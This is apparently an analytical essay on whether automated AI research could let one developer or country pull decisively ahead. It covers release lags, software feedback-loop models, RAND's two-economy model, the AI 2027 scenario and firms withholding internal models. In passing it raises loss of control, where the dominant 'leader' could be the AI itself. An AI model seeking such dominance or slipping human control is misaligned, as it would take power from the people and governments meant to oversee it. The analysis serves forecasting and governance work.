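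The other developers might also form a coalition. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a research coalition would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI progress depended on a few brilliant people talking face to face. That objection looks weaker now that progress depends heavily on computing power, which allies can pool. He also remarked that a successful coalition would have a decisive advantage of its own. This is true by definition, but a broad alliance with that advantage would be much less worrying than a single company with it.

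A company would find it especially hard to overpower everyone else economically. In 2014 Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Larger projects would need a smaller multiple, so a team with $100 billion would need to become only about 100 times as productive. One commenter objected that a project might need to defeat only the world's armies, or could steal wealth instead of producing it. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would seize the assets of a company that had become so dominant. But he accepted that a major country could get far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily, which is one reason the gap between countries matters more than the gap between companies.

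The best reply to the sceptical case is that most of these obstacles are much weaker against a leader that is very far ahead. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, AI at level 30 might overwhelm level 15 but not level 29. If each level takes four months at today's pace, a follower four months behind is one level behind. But if the leader then speeds up tenfold and the follower doesn't, the gap after four months is ten levels. Aschenbrenner similarly writes that a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from "substantially superhuman AI systems". A leader that far ahead might find a way around a nuclear deterrent, or out-argue the politicians trying to organise a coalition.

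Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that people might lose control of an AI that improved so fast. This risk is a strong argument against racing, because a government gains nothing by winning if it can't control the AI. It is a much weaker argument against the prediction that a single leader will emerge, since that leader could be the AI itself.

The reply shows that a follower can be close in time without being close enough in ability to protect itself, but it doesn't establish that any particular gap would defeat a nuclear power. Gan's model of two equally capable countries depends on how many months of full-speed progress would make a secret lead decisive. Gan tries values from 0 to 18 months because there is no evidence from which to estimate the true one. He also points out that a country can overtake its rival during a pause and still lose the race afterwards, so a temporary lead is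 decisive only if the leader can use it while it lasts.

### What the 2022 to 2025 record measured

The record mostly measures leads in calendar time, with all nine leads between companies given in days and most estimates for open-weight and Chinese models in months. Politicians also use calendar time. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States could agree on an AI safety protocol with China only because it was ahead. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) said the lead might be slim, citing the Commerce Department's estimate of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If American research became ten times as fast and China's did not speed up until it reached the same level, an eight-month lag would become a gap of 80 months of ordinary progress, but if China shared the speed-up from the start, the gap would remain eight months of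 ordinary progress.

Epoch AI's index measures capability gaps, and OpenAI's lead of 7.5 points at the end of 2024 shows that a gap could be substantial even when the lag was under four months. But those gaps reflect the pace of progress when people did most of the research. The argument for a single leader depends on how large the gap would be after AI has taken over that work, and whether it would let the leader defeat rivals that still have armies and nuclear weapons.

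The lags still limit how long a leader can have any particular ability to itself. If the 84-day median held during a tenfold speed-up, the gap would equal about 28 months of ordinary progress, but a rival would still acquire each new ability within three months. A leader that could disable its rivals' defences in a week would have plenty of time. One that needed a year to build weapons would have to start while its rivals were three months from having the same designs, and would also have to stop them from using their existing nuclear weapons.

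## Would automated AI research widen the gaps?

If one developer's research suddenly ran ten times as fast as its rivals', even a short lead could become a very large gap. The usual explanation is a software feedback loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms, which produce still better AI, without new hardware. A small lead would keep growing, as in the dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe, only if the loop kept accelerating and outpaced the diffusion that has kept followers close so far.

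### How strong the loop is

"Software" means everything that improves AI apart from more or better chips, including algorithms, training data and post-training. A stands for the efficiency of a company's software, so doubling A doubles the AI work the company gets from the same chips. The strength of the loop depends on r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times A doubles when the total research effort to date on software doubles.

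Improvements get harder to find, so each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of A also doubles the amount of research done per month. Therefore

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes more. The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes two months.

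| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.5 months | 49 months |
| 1 | 2 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 3 weeks | 13 months |
| 3.5 | 17 hours | 5 months |

The 17 hours should not be taken literally. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out that developers need about three months to train a new top model, although fine-tuning is much quicker. They cite Epoch AI's estimates of r, which run from 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of AI, and an estimate of 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) from Forethought, the organisation they work with, which studies the transition to advanced AI. They put the chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself at about 50%, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

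These estimates are uncertain partly because nobody knows how fast software is improving now. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. At a tenfold rate, efficiency doubles every 3.6 months. Published estimates for pretraining alone range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

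The estimate of r depends heavily on how fast software improves. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) uses rough figures for an AI company whose software becomes three times as efficient each year, while its research compute grows 3.7-fold and its research labour 2.3-fold. If compute accounts for two-thirds of the research input and labour for one-third, r is about 0.95. If software instead improved tenfold a year with the same inputs, r would be about 2. The feedback loop would gradually slow if r were 0.95 and keep accelerating if r were 2.

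### Experiments need compute

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI had already warned, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, that the simple model assumes mental work alone drives progress. If compute and labour contribute in the proportions above and the stock of chips is fixed, doubling the AI labour multiplies the research input by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase, and the effective r falls to a third of its original value. An r of 0.95 becomes 0.32, and an r of 2 becomes 0.67. Of the estimates from 0.8 to 3.5, only those above 3 would still be above 1.

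For experiments on small models, however, a company whose better software halves the compute needed to train a model can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, so both inputs double and r isn't reduced. This doesn't hold if researchers can learn what they need only from runs close to the size of the largest models, which keep getting larger.

Ho describes a reason to think that software progress depends on the size of training runs. Researchers found that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ operations, the advantage of a modern Transformer exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Some of what looks like rapid invention may therefore result from using more compute. If so, software progress would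 slow sharply once companies stopped enlarging their training runs. Ho does not consider this settled, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations and left out gains from better data.

How badly a shortage of chips would hurt also depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that it might, because more labour can go into designing experiments carefully and choosing which ones to run. Economists often describe such trade-offs with this formula, where C is compute, L is labour and both start at 1:

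pace of research = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The lower ρ is, the harder it is to replace one input with the other. With ρ at −0.2 and compute fixed, ten times as much labour makes research 2.8 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it about 10 times as fast. Even unlimited labour would make research no more than 32 times as fast. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* also puts the limit at about 30 for this value of ρ.

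A limit of 30 would prevent endless acceleration but still allow the tenfold speed-up that can turn a short lead into a large gap. The compute objection is therefore a stronger argument against an unlimited intelligence explosion than against one developer dominating.

AI could also ease the shortage by improving chips. Davidson and colleagues describe two slower loops, in which AI designs better chips and robots build more of them. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% if AI automates chip design as well as software, and at about 90% if it automates chip production too. But making new chips in quantity takes many months and building factories takes years, so a loop that depended on chips would give followers more time than one that ran on software alone. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have essential parts of the supply chain, so they would share in the resulting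 power.

### Two developers, each with its own loop

A strong loop speeds up whoever has it, including the follower. To see what happens to the gap, let D be the number of software doublings by which the leader is ahead, and g the leader's speed in doublings per month. The follower has a fraction c of the leader's compute, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month. Using the simple version of the loop, in which research input is compute multiplied by the quality of a developer's own AI,

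monthly change in D = g × (1 − c × 2^(D/r) ÷ 2^D) − δ × D

The follower's AI is worse, which slows its research by a factor of 2^D. But its next improvements are easier to find, which speeds it up by a factor of 2^(D/r). If r is 1, the two effects cancel and only compute and diffusion matter.

Suppose the leader's software doubles every six months (g = 1/6 doublings a month), the follower has half as much compute (c = 0.5), and diffusion closes 10% of the gap a month (δ = 0.1). The gap then settles at g × (1 − c) ÷ δ, which is 0.83 doublings, or five months of the leader's progress. The 10% figure is close to the 10.6% that Gan chose to fit a hypothetical race between two countries, and nobody has measured the actual rate.

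If automation makes both developers three times as fast but diffusion stays at 10%, the gap settles at 2.5 doublings, although the follower is still five months behind. If diffusion also becomes three times as fast, the gap stays at 0.83 doublings and the lag falls below two months. If diffusion stops instead, the gap grows by a quarter of a doubling every month without limit. An advantage in compute can therefore widen the gap even if the loop isn't accelerating.

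If r is below 1, the gap eventually levels off even without diffusion, because the leader runs into harder problems. If r is 0.8 and the follower has half the leader's compute, the follower ends up four doublings behind.

If r is above 1, the leader's better AI matters more than the follower's easier problems. A small gap between two developers with equal compute then grows if

g × (1 − 1/r) × ln 2 > δ

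The next table turns this condition into a speed. The gap grows if the leader's software doubles in less time than the table shows.

| r | Diffusion closes 1% a month | 10% a month | 30% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | never grows | never grows | never grows |
| 1.2 | 11.6 months | 1.2 months | 12 days |
| 2 | 35 months | 3.5 months | 1.2 months |
| 3.5 | 50 months | 5.0 months | 1.7 months |

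With r at 1.2 and diffusion at 10%, a doubling every two months is too slow for the gap to grow. But each doubling is faster than the last, so the leader eventually progresses fast enough for the gap to grow. If the follower starts one doubling behind, the gap shrinks to about 0.77 doublings over the first nine months, then grows back to one by about month 14 and reaches two by month 17. Two developers could therefore get closer for most of a year after full automation and still end up far apart.

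The follower's calendar lag shrinks throughout this example, from just over two months to about 11 days. With equal compute, the follower goes through the same stages as the leader a little later, and diffusion can only shorten that delay. The software loop can make the gap in ability much larger, but the lag can grow only if the leader has more compute or the follower has some other disadvantage.

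All this assumes that diffusion continues at a fixed rate and that the loop doesn't run out of improvements. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could become about 10¹³ times as efficient before it reached physical limits, so the leader's software could improve a great deal before then. After that, followers would have time to catch up, unless the leader had already used its advantage.

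### RAND's model of two economies

A larger model examines whether such a gap would carry over into wealth. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, follows two economies that start level, except that one has a temporary head start in artificial general intelligence. The model tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. The equation for the first is

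yearly change in technology gap = head start + λ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

If λ is negative, the technology gap tends to close as knowledge spreads. If λ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can, and the gap becomes self-reinforcing. The last term represents what the leader learns from using AI more widely. Wider use also raises income, which pays for more hardware, which allows still wider use.

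Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 sets of parameters, drawn at random from wide ranges, and head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. A run counted as extreme if one economy's income per person reached 100 times the other's within 20 years and the gap was still widening. That requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the other. Between 39% and 62% of runs were extreme, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. About 20% of runs converged.

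A short head start for the leader only partly protected the follower from falling far behind. When investment responded quickly, 46% of runs with a three-month head start reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 62% of runs with a 24-month head start. Reaching that gap took about 10 years on average if λ was positive. For the other cases, Sytsma's summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 14.5 years.

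These percentages are not forecasts. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96%, had a positive λ, meaning that the technology gap reinforced itself. But Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of all runs had a positive λ by assumption. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. The headline result therefore depends mostly on how likely one thinks a positive λ is, which can't be determined from the model.

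The upper limit of 0.50 also assumes away close competition. To get it, Sytsma took a scenario from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which automation makes software progress four times as fast. Sytsma then assumed that half of software progress counts towards the quality of a country's technology, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up to itself. With software now improving at a continuous rate of 1.4 a year, this gives

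λ = 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

The calculation assumes that only the leader has automated AI research. The model keeps λ that high for the next 20 years, but there would be little reason for it to stay there if a follower automated its own research three months later.

Eighty of the remaining 82 extreme runs came from reinvestment in hardware, which could widen the gap even if everyone's AI were equally good. Sytsma also tested a package of strict controls on the leader's chips and supply chains, imposed once its income reached five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented 93% of the hundredfold gaps that didn't involve a positive λ but only about 12% of those that did.

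The model assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that its owners can control it, and it leaves out alliances and war. Economies can still diverge in a version where replacement is imperfect. But all the results concern national economies, not companies. OpenAI and Google buy from the same chip suppliers, hire from the same pool of researchers and answer to the same government, so a gap between them would not grow the way the model describes. For countries, the model is a useful warning. DeepSeek showed that a Chinese company could match an American AI model, but not that China could match American spending on data centres or American use of AI.

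### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson considers a more extreme version of the same idea in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today's economies grow roughly exponentially, so two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. If AI and robots could do all work, output could buy more workers, who would produce more output, and growth might keep speeding up. Davidson illustrates this with

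Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k is the same for every economy. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the other with 40%. The formula sends the first bloc's output to infinity at a definite date, which real physical limits would prevent. When 90% of the time to that date has passed, its share has risen to 86%, and at 99% it is 98%. The smaller bloc has been growing all along and has nearly tripled its output.

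Trade weakens the argument because countries that trade freely grow as a single bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could outgrow it by trading only with each other. A leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest without trading with them. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI, and points out that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

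Davidson finds one objection most convincing, which is that the technology would spread to other countries. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, because foreign factories and workers would make the AI more valuable. A German manufacturer could use American AI to build new kinds of robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid sales that made the country richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the others, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

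One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects it to become much easier to keep research secret. If AIs did all the sensitive research, no human employees would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. This is a good reason not to assume that diffusion would speed up along with research. But it doesn't apply to a company that sells its best model, since customers can still learn from the model's outputs.

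Davidson also asks whether one company could do it. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating research first and then buying most of the world's AI chips. Before a rival caught up, it would then have to build over $400 trillion worth of physical capital, more than everyone else has. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months, its robots and factories would have to double every month, since nine doublings give $512 trillion. Forethought had estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI. Davidson later added that faster doubling seemed more plausible if a software explosion came first, but he still called the outcome unlikely. The record from 2022 to 2025 is most relevant to the monopoly, which no developer came close to having.

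### The front-runner in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months and uses its own AI to speed up its research. As the research improves the AI, the AI speeds up the research further, until the company is working many times faster. By late 2027, its decisions largely determine what happens to everyone.

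A common objection is that real developers are closer together. Of the nine leads between GPT-4 and the end of 2025, only three lasted longer than three months, and only GPT-4's lasted longer than nine months. After a tenfold speed-up, a six-month lag could mean a gap of five years of ordinary progress, but a three-week lag only about seven months. If lags were that short, several companies might automate their research at nearly the same time, and governments would have to deal with all of them.

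The objection is weaker than it first appears. The scenario compares what companies have internally, whereas the nine leads compare models on sale. The scenario also doesn't require the lead to stay long throughout. By October 2027 in the story, after Chinese spies have stolen one of OpenBrain's models, China's leading AI company is only two months behind, yet OpenBrain still ends up with far more capable AI in one of the two endings. But the single front-runner is an assumption of the story and isn't derived from the software loop. The equation for two developers doesn't explain why one of a group of equals would get ahead in the first place.

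### How much AI speeds up AI research now

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, which Google credited to more compute and organisational investment.

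The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's article *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both accounts could be true, since AI might contribute a great deal to each new model while improvements get harder to find, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The lab also released several models between the two statements. The October report deserves more weight for now, because it rests on measurements and a company has little commercial reason to understate its progress.

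Code is only part of research, so the ability to choose good experiments may matter more. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Opus 5.5 drew the conclusions. The study compared Opus 5.5 with the best attempt at each task by any of 24 recruited experts, and found that it used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently. AI's efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

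This is some of the best evidence against the compute objection. A company whose AI gets the same knowledge from less than half the compute can experiment as if it had more than twice as many chips. But eight tasks are a small sample, and nobody has shown that the advantage carries over to the largest training runs. The advantage also doesn't automatically favour one developer, because other companies can use Opus 5.5's judgment too as long as Anthropic sells it.

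There is little sign so far that lags have grown as AI has taken over more of the coding. In May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were about 3 points apart on Epoch AI's index, less than half of OpenAI's lead over Google at the end of 2024. In late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* ranked Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models above Google's newest release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the best closed models at its November release.

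This is only slightly reassuring. At Ho's best guess of a doubling every 3.6 months, the equation for two developers predicts that the gap between equals won't widen, even with fully automated research, if r is 1.2 and diffusion closes 10% of the gap each month. But people still direct most of the research, so a close race in 2026 is only weak evidence that developers won't diverge later.

### What divergence would look like

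The earliest sign would probably be one company's capability rising faster than its compute and research staff could explain, with the acceleration continuing from one model to the next. A single jump would not be enough, since OpenAI's reasoning models opened a gap that Google closed within months. Google's steady index is evidence that no such acceleration had happened there by October 2026.

The best measure of divergence between companies is the gap in ability, because the calendar lag can shrink while that gap grows. Divergence would have strong support if the same developer led through several generations of models and its margin grew each time, especially on unsaturated tests of research ability. The evidence would be stronger if rivals had similar amounts of compute, since a leader with far more chips could pull away without any software feedback loop. Evidence that the leader's best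 model for AI research was one its rivals couldn't use would also support divergence.

For countries, Sytsma recommends tracking how fast each one spreads AI through its economy, how much it invests in hardware, and how much its models improve through use. A country could lose ground on all three while its best model stayed only months behind.

Experiments could narrow the range for r before any gap opens. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets to measure how much progress depends on chips and how much on ideas. They also suggest testing how software improvements perform at different scales, and separating gains from better data from gains from better algorithms. If teams with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress, the compute objection would be much weaker. If they made almost none, a software loop on fixed hardware would be unlikely to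 keep accelerating, and the distribution of chips would matter more than which developer automated research first.

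## What happens to followers when leaders withhold their best models?

Almost every lag in the record compares models on sale. A company can finish a model months before it sells it, and use it for its own research in the meantime. If leaders hold their models back for longer than followers do, release dates make the followers look closer than they are:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

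Google took 338 days after GPT-4's release to match it with Gemini 1.5 Pro. But OpenAI had waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, as Cloutier and colleagues point out. If Google released Gemini as soon as it was ready, Google finished its model 556 days after OpenAI did. If Google also waited 218 days, the lag was 338 days. The true figure is probably between the two.

### How long companies have held models back

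The table lists some of the better-documented delays. They start from different kinds of event, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Released model | Earlier internal milestone | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished in August 2022 | March 2023 | 218 days |
| First Claude | Anthropic chose to wait, shortly before ChatGPT | 2023 | About 6 months |
| o1-preview | Early version of the method existed by November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months |
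| o3 | OpenAI announced results in December 2024 | April 2025 | 117 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026 (assumed) | June 2026 | About 114 days |

Safety was the main reason for the two earliest delays. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes six months of safety research and testing, and gives fear of starting a race as one reason for them. OpenAI also asked expert forecasters how the launch would affect other developers, and they predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would reduce how much it sped those developers up. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had similar worries about the first Claude, and that waiting had "real commercial consequences" because ChatGPT came out first.

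The o1 figure comes from *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research. It starts from the first known signs of Q*, an internal OpenAI project. Q* was an early version of the method rather than the finished model, so OpenAI probably had o1 itself for less than ten months.

Cost also mattered with o3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that a preview version scored 76% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in December 2024, and 88% with much more compute. The o3 that OpenAI sold in April 2025 was a different model and scored 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI said the product would use less compute per question than the preview. Customers therefore got less than OpenAI had shown it could do, although some of the drop is probably because OpenAI had trained the preview on much of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and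 had not trained the released model directly on it.

Competition then pushed companies to release faster. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the average time between the leading companies' releases fell from 213 days up to 2024 to 120 in the reasoning era and 51 since late 2025. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that in February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that without the right safeguards the model might help someone make a bioweapon. Anthropic was hurrying to keep up with its rivals at the time. Buck and Anders guess that, for information that helps with AI safety, working inside a frontier company is now worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Their guess is about safety information, so it is only a loose guide to how far ahead internal models are.

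Even a short delay in releasing a model can hide a large gap in capability. The top score on Epoch's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a 114-day delay corresponds to about 4.4 points, more than OpenAI's 2.7-point lead over Google in May 2026.

### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale but let some outsiders, including UK AISI, test it. Mythos was one of the two models that had shown large jumps in hacking ability. Anthropic published its own evaluation results about a month after its staff began using the model, so rivals knew roughly what it could do.

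Governments can also delay or reverse a release. In June the US Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off everyone's access to them, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Fable was back on sale by July. Axios suggested that American companies might now be wary of showing their strongest models at all.

By November the hidden gap seemed to have become much larger. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told her that many employees no longer thought these models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and Mills does not measure the gap, but in the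 replies she reports, neither company disputes that the stronger models exist. An Anthropic mathematician also used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is public evidence of what these models can do.

On 30 November Amodei announced several delays at Anthropic. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further. The six-week delay in Johnson's headline applies instead to training, which Anthropic moved from November to January, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

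Pausing releases deprives followers of a model to learn from while Anthropic can keep using it, but pausing training slows Anthropic down and gives followers time to catch up.

A release pause also makes the public record harder to interpret. Epoch AI can only score models with enough public benchmark results, so its estimates of how far followers lag exclude unreleased models. If leaders stop releasing, a Chinese model could match every released model while falling further behind the models leaders use internally. Followers may be holding models back too. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, told Axios that Chinese developers might well have very good private models, though he offered no evidence.

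### What followers lose

The most obvious loss for followers is distillation, because they can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use. A leader can withhold its best model and still sell AI. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to train a large model, keep it private, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Followers could then distil only the cheaper models.

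Followers also can't study a product that hasn't been released, and Cloutier and colleagues think rivals work out each new advance by studying a working product. A public model can also help its maker's rivals directly. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists the use of American models among the things that help Chinese developers, along with smuggled chips, purchased training environments and espionage. If the best model for AI research stays private, only its owner's researchers can use it.

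Withholding a model may also keep rivals from learning that a method works. OpenAI had an early version of its reasoning method by November 2023, but the wave of rival reasoning models came only after it released o1-preview ten months later. DeepSeek's followed 130 days after that release. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method. This suggests that seeing the method work helped rivals more than the rumours had. The timing might be partly a coincidence, because DeepSeek's base model, V3, wasn't ready until late 2024.

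A company that withholds its best model can keep rivals from learning what the model can do only if it doesn't disclose its results. Anthropic published Mythos's test scores, and every other developer learned from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis what an AI system could now do. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

### What followers keep

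Knowledge can still spread when leaders withhold their models, because people talk and change jobs. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists "tacit knowledge transfer between scientists" among the factors that can speed up AI development across countries. Buck and Anders estimate that a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider does not. They add that some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors. More than two dozen people discussed the internal models with Mills for her article, a sign of how hard secrecy is. However, knowing that a strong model exists is much less useful than knowing how to build it.

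Theft becomes more attractive when a leader keeps a model private, because rivals can't pay for access to its abilities, as they mostly can with a public model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that outsiders would find it especially hard to judge how much damage a stolen unreleased model could do. Anthropic seems to take the risk seriously. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company would use the extra time partly to improve "the security guarding its model weights". A theft would let a follower catch up only once, and it would need other ways to keep up.

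Rivals can also make the same discovery themselves. In 2022, Google DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. According to Buck and Anders, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them. Keeping the laws secret therefore gave none of the three companies an advantage over the other two.

Between 2022 and 2025, the leading American companies probably kept up with one another mainly through independent work, since their releases often came too close together for copying. Employees moving between companies also helped. Chinese companies and open-weight developers relied more on published research, on seeing what the leaders' products could do, and on distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, thinks people exaggerate the importance of distillation. He agrees that it gives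 a model a very good start in reasoning, but doesn't accept that it is the main source of Chinese progress. There is little public evidence that theft made much difference, although successful thefts might never become public.

If this ranking is right, withholding would hurt distant followers much more than close ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could stay roughly level while other developers fell further behind. In the earlier equation for two developers, a follower with half the leader's compute settles five months of progress behind if diffusion closes 10% of the gap each month, and ten months behind if withholding cuts that rate to 5%.

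### Mythos, Kimi and the distillation crackdown

Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos private is the best test so far of what withholding a model does. About five months after Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic warned that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. Open-weight models usually trail by six to seven months in hacking, so withholding Mythos doesn't seem to have slowed Zhipu much. But OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, which had similar hacking ability, and Anthropic had published what Mythos could do. The case shows that one company achieves little by withholding a model while a competitor sells something comparable. It is weak evidence about what would happen if all the leaders kept their models private.

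Moonshot's Kimi K3 also seemed to show that followers were keeping up. In July it trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's index. In *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as saying the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that K3 came out 37 days after Fable but doubts that the benchmarks show real parity. If Anthropic had a model of Fable's standard in mid-February, K3 was about 151 days behind it, minus however long Moonshot held K3 before releasing it. Even this estimate understates the lag, because K3 scored below Fable. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind the best public models when it came out in early November.

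Later that month, Chinese developers showed signs of trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic had strengthened their safeguards against distillation, and on 19 November a US rule began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not finished it, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One anonymous source blamed the safeguards in part, and said the chip rule could delay the model until 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, said the result could be a lag of up to nine months.

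Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about two weeks before the chip rule took effect, so the model doesn't refute this forecast. The forecast is also arithmetically plausible. Suppose each Moonshot model is 64 days behind at release, and the lag grows by a day each day until the next release. The average lag is then about five months with releases every six months, and about eight with yearly releases. Neither figure includes any harm to the models from losing distillation. If distillation had cut the compute Chinese companies needed by a factor of three, and the safeguards reduced that factor to 1.8, the lag would grow by another two months at the illustrative growth rates given earlier.

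A single nine-month lag in 2027 could be ordinary variation, because it lies well within the range of lags that Epoch AI has found for Chinese models since 2023. It would also be hard to tell how much of the lag came from losing distillation and how much from losing chips. Chinese developers are also adapting. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes how Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs.

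### The pressure to sell

Leading developers have had strong commercial reasons to release their best models soon after building them. They need revenue from customers to pay for chips, and a model loses much of its value once a rival sells a better one. Buck and Anders doubt that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views* also mentioned leaks and the industry's habit of boasting about its models as obstacles to secrecy. Even so, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release.

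The pressure to release models may already be easing for Anthropic. It raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, Ortutay reports, so it can delay a release more easily than it could in 2022. Its shares rose on news of the delays (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't treat the pause as a disaster. A company can also earn money by selling weaker models or finished products while keeping its strongest model for its own research.

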